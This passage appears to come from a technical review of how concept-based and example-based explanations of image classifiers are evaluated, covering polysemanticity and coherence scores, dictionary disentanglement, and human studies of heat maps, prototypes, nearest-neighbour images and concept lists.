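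The models' predictions mostly depend on a few concepts, although many more are active. An average CUB photograph activates 615 concepts in DN-CBM, 256 in MSAE and 95 in CFM. A short list of the most useful concepts would be a reasonably faithful summary of what most of these models' predictions depend on, but less so for CFM.

A steep deletion curve doesn't show what the concepts mean, since shuffling their names at random would leave the curve unchanged. Setting a concept to zero can also give it an unusual value. In SALF-CBM and DCBM, almost every concept is nonzero in every photograph, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from giving the classification head inputs unlike any in its training data.

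### Whether a concept keeps responding to the same thing

A concept is easier to understand if it responds to similar things in different photographs. To measure this, Alshami and colleagues draw a heat map for the concept in each image where it is active. They also run DINOv2 on the image to get a feature vector F_p for every position p. If a_p is the share of the heat at that position, the vector

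v(x) = Σ a_p F_p(x)

summarises what the concept responded to in image x. After rescaling these vectors to length 1, they calculate

semantic coherence = average of v(x) · v(x′) over all pairs of images

Coherence, the average similarity over all pairs of a concept's images, can fail to reveal that the concept has two meanings. Suppose a concept responds to wheels in eight images and to hooves in seven, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them. Of the 105 pairs, 49 are within a group and 56 are between groups, so the coherence is 0.47. A concept whose 15 images all have a similarity of 0.47 to each other gets the same score.

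A polysemantic concept, which responds to several visually unrelated things, should split into separate groups. The Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS) therefore takes the 15 images that activate a concept most and sorts their vectors into two to six clusters with k-means. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For one image, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for example, it is 0.75. The method averages this over the images, keeps the best clustering for each concept, and counts the concept as polysemantic if its silhouette score reaches a threshold τ. VPS is the share of such concepts, so lower is better.

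The table shows the results for MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, with τ = 0.10.

| Model | Polysemantic concepts | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1% | 0.267 |
| DCBM | 38.1% | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 61.7% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2% | 0.160 |

Coherence was also weak on the three datasets with labelled parts, and weaker on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. MSAE had the highest average coherence, though its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent. The scores were probably low because some parts are so small. An eye covers about 0.3% of a Pascal-Part image on average, while one cell of SALF-CBM's 7 by 7 maps covers 2%, so most of the area highlighted for "eye" must lie outside the eye.

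The two models with nested autoencoders, CFM and MSAE, had the fewest polysemantic concepts on all three collections. When Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with two other networks, CFM and MSAE still did best at low thresholds, but some rankings changed at higher ones. Part of the difference between models may also come from the heat maps. CFM and SALF-CBM produce their own, while the other three need a separate method. The choice of heat map strongly affected the grounding scores of models with labelled concepts.

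### Why a score based on words disagreed

An older measure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy (CPE), uses language instead of visual features. It cuts out the region that a concept responds to in each of its 15 strongest images, asks a vision-language model for short descriptions and merges those that mean the same. If q_i is the share of descriptions with meaning i, and there are n meanings, the score is

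CPE = −Σ q_i ln q_i / ln n

The score is 1 if all meanings are equally common and close to 0 if one dominates. By this measure, all five models were highly polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst.

Alshami and colleagues attribute the high CPE scores to the measure. They argue that words can merge things that look different or miss fine visual details, and that cutting out a region requires an arbitrary threshold. Merging would make CPE too low, so it can't explain the high scores. Missed details are a better explanation. If a concept responds to a curly texture, a vision-language model may describe the cut-outs as "poodle", "carpet" and "wig", so one visual property counts as three meanings. A badly cut region that includes other objects has the same effect.

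In a user study comparing both scores with human judgement, 45 people looked at highlighted image regions for 60 concepts and judged whether each concept had one meaning or several. Their answers agreed fairly well with one another (0.70 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and correlated at 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. Alshami and colleagues call both correlations statistically significant, but with 60 concepts a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant, and the one for CPE does not. VPS is evidently the better score, though still a rough substitute for asking people. The user study is a more important check because two of the designers of VPS also helped to develop CFM.

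### Directions that repeat each other

Two concepts in a dictionary may point in almost the same direction, so that an explanation lists the same property twice. For sparse autoencoders, Alshami and colleagues measure how far each direction d_i differs from the other K − 1:

disentanglement of d_i = 1 − (1/(K − 1)) Σ max(0, cos(d_i, d_j))

A dictionary's score is the average over all its directions. The dictionary from the earlier example of three bird photographs, with directions (1, 2) and (1, 0), scores 0.55. Adding (3, 4), which only combines the other two, lowers the score to 0.32.

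DN-CBM, MSAE and CFM all scored highly, with MSAE and CFM closest to 1. These scores are weak evidence because almost any large dictionary would score well. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space, like the one DN-CBM uses, are nearly at right angles and would score about 0.99. Even if every direction had an exact duplicate, the average would hardly change, because the duplicate would be one of thousands of comparisons.

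### Judging predictions from heat maps and prototypes

Automatic scores can't show whether an explanation helps a person decide if a prediction is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, through 19 studies with 50 online participants each. They compared two sources of heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Grad-CAM draws heat maps for an already trained network, while BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions and shows it as a heat map.

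In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. Guessing would give 50% in the first task and 25% in the second. These are the results for birds:

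| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the right class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. The ranking of the methods depended on the task. In the agreement task, people accepted the most wrong predictions with Grad-CAM. In the distinction task, they did best with Grad-CAM when the model was right, but hardly better than guessing when it was wrong. A study that uses only one of these tasks can therefore favour the wrong method.

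Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06, and ProtoPNet's scores showed no significant relation to the ratings either. People got 86.5% of the answers right in a simple exercise with a decision tree, so the tree format itself did not confuse them. Despite their results, participants liked explanations and wanted a model without them to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

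*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the similarity values that ProtoPNet bases its decision on. This is a fair objection to the comparison between methods, since a user who saw the values might do better. But a user who can't see why two patches are similar would have to take those values on trust, so showing them would not prevent over-trust.

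### Neighbours that make wrong answers convincing

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested training images as explanations in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. Their simplest classifier labels a new photograph by an equal vote among the 20 nearest training images. Two others rerank the 50 nearest images by their five best-matching pairs of image patches, then use a vote among the top 20. In one example, the simplest classifier labeled an ibex as a parachute because of the cloudy blue sky, while patch matching relied on the animal and labeled it correctly.

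The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of explanation and image collection. For each photograph, they saw the model's answer and confidence, along with up to five stored images of the predicted class, and decided whether the answer was correct. For patch matching, boxes marked the matching parts. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The first three columns are for birds (CUB).

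| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 41% | 90% | 81.6% |
| Nearest images | 64.8% | 33% | 96% | 75.8% |
| Patch matching (EMD-Corr) | 67.6% | 50% | 85% | 78.9% |
| Patch matching (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 53% | 86% | 77.2% |

On bird images, people who saw the nearest images noticed fewer errors than people who saw no explanation, possibly because the nearest images resemble the photograph whether or not the answer is right. The display also left out neighbours from other classes, and seeing those might have raised doubts. Patch matching helped people reject wrong answers, partly by making them more sceptical in general, since they also rejected more right answers. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 66% when the researchers showed the same images without the boxes, so the boxes themselves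 helped.

On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation. The groups are not strictly comparable, because each judged a different classifier's answers on different photographs. But ImageNet contains many familiar objects, and a person who already knows what a toaster looks like may gain little from more pictures of toasters.

Choosing example images for clarity can make an explanation less faithful to the model. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) selects neighbours that represent the predicted class well, to help people spot errors. These neighbours were on average 6.87 from the new image, compared with 4.92 for the ordinary nearest neighbours. In an NW head with a temperature of 1, an image at the larger distance would get a seventh of the weight of one at the smaller distance, so the explanation would show images that had little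 effect on the prediction.

Named concepts don't reliably prevent over-trust either. In Bogani and colleagues' email study of 363 people, those who saw the model's concepts were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. But the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind. Incorrect explanations can also worsen people's performance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which they made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. It also describes one in which people still did worse at recognising architectural styles after the help had ended.

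### Pictures that share the wrong thing

People who see several similar images have to work out which similarity matters. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people notice that a model relies on an irrelevant similarity. Their 59 participants rated a simulated classifier that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that the classifier supposedly treated as similar. The researchers varied whether these images matched the original in the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, and whether they matched in the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

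On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the classifier 60.1 when all five images matched in distance and 48.5 when they did not. Ratings did not differ significantly between matching backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6), although matching backgrounds should have lowered the rating because they suggest that the classifier relies on the place. Only five participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, even though an instruction video had warned everyone that too much similarity could mean the classifier would fail on other images.

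The experiment used an invented classifier, so it tests only how people interpret such pictures. It still casts doubt on whether users will discover a model's reliance on backgrounds by looking at neighbouring images.

In one common test of discovered concepts, people see several images of a concept and one intruder and have to find the intruder. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), which used this test in a study with 72 people, gives an example in which the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Participants can pick it for either reason, so a correct answer doesn't show that they agree on what the concept is. The participants therefore also had to name concepts in one or two words.

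### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts appeared in a photograph of a scene. The interface used their answers to calculate scores for four classes, and participants had to work out which class the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

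| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Model's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

People spent more time on longer lists and overlooked more concepts, but were no better at identifying the prediction. Even with eight concepts, they did only slightly better than with example images, which took less time. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

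Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on participants' preferences and a gradual decline in performance. The study did not identify a point at which people could no longer cope, and nobody had to mark more than 32 concepts. DN-CBM activates far more than that, with 615 concepts in an average bird photograph. A display could show only the few concepts with the largest effect, and the steep deletion curves support this for most of the five models.

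### Applying the tests to kernel regression

Deletion tests suit an NW head well, and Wang and Sabuncu's support influence is already an exact deletion test for a single stored image. Removing stored images one at a time, in order of weight, would give a full deletion curve without rerunning the backbone.

A deletion curve can be flat because the evidence is plentiful, even when the images on the screen are important. In the earlier crow example, each of the 29 stored crows has 148 times the weight of any other bird. Removing the ten crows that a screen might show would lower the probability of "crow" from 43% to about 33%, but every other species would still have only about 0.3%. The prediction would not change until the last crow was removed, because one crow outweighs the roughly 29 stored birds of any other species. The insertion curve shows that the crows matter, because restoring a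 single one is enough for the right prediction.

One could calculate semantic coherence for the images with the highest weights, using heat maps such as those of SIC to mark the relevant regions. Clustering the same images could show whether a prediction combines several unrelated kinds of resemblance. An NW head has no dictionary of concepts that recur from image to image, so both scores would describe only the neighbours of one photograph, and dictionary disentanglement doesn't apply.

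Alshami and colleagues ran their benchmark only on concept bottleneck models, and none of the human studies described here used an NW head. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested a nearest-image classifier in which all neighbours counted equally and users saw only images from the predicted class. An NW head could also show users the strongest neighbours from other classes, each with its weight. The same yes-or-no task could test whether this added information helps people reject wrong predictions.
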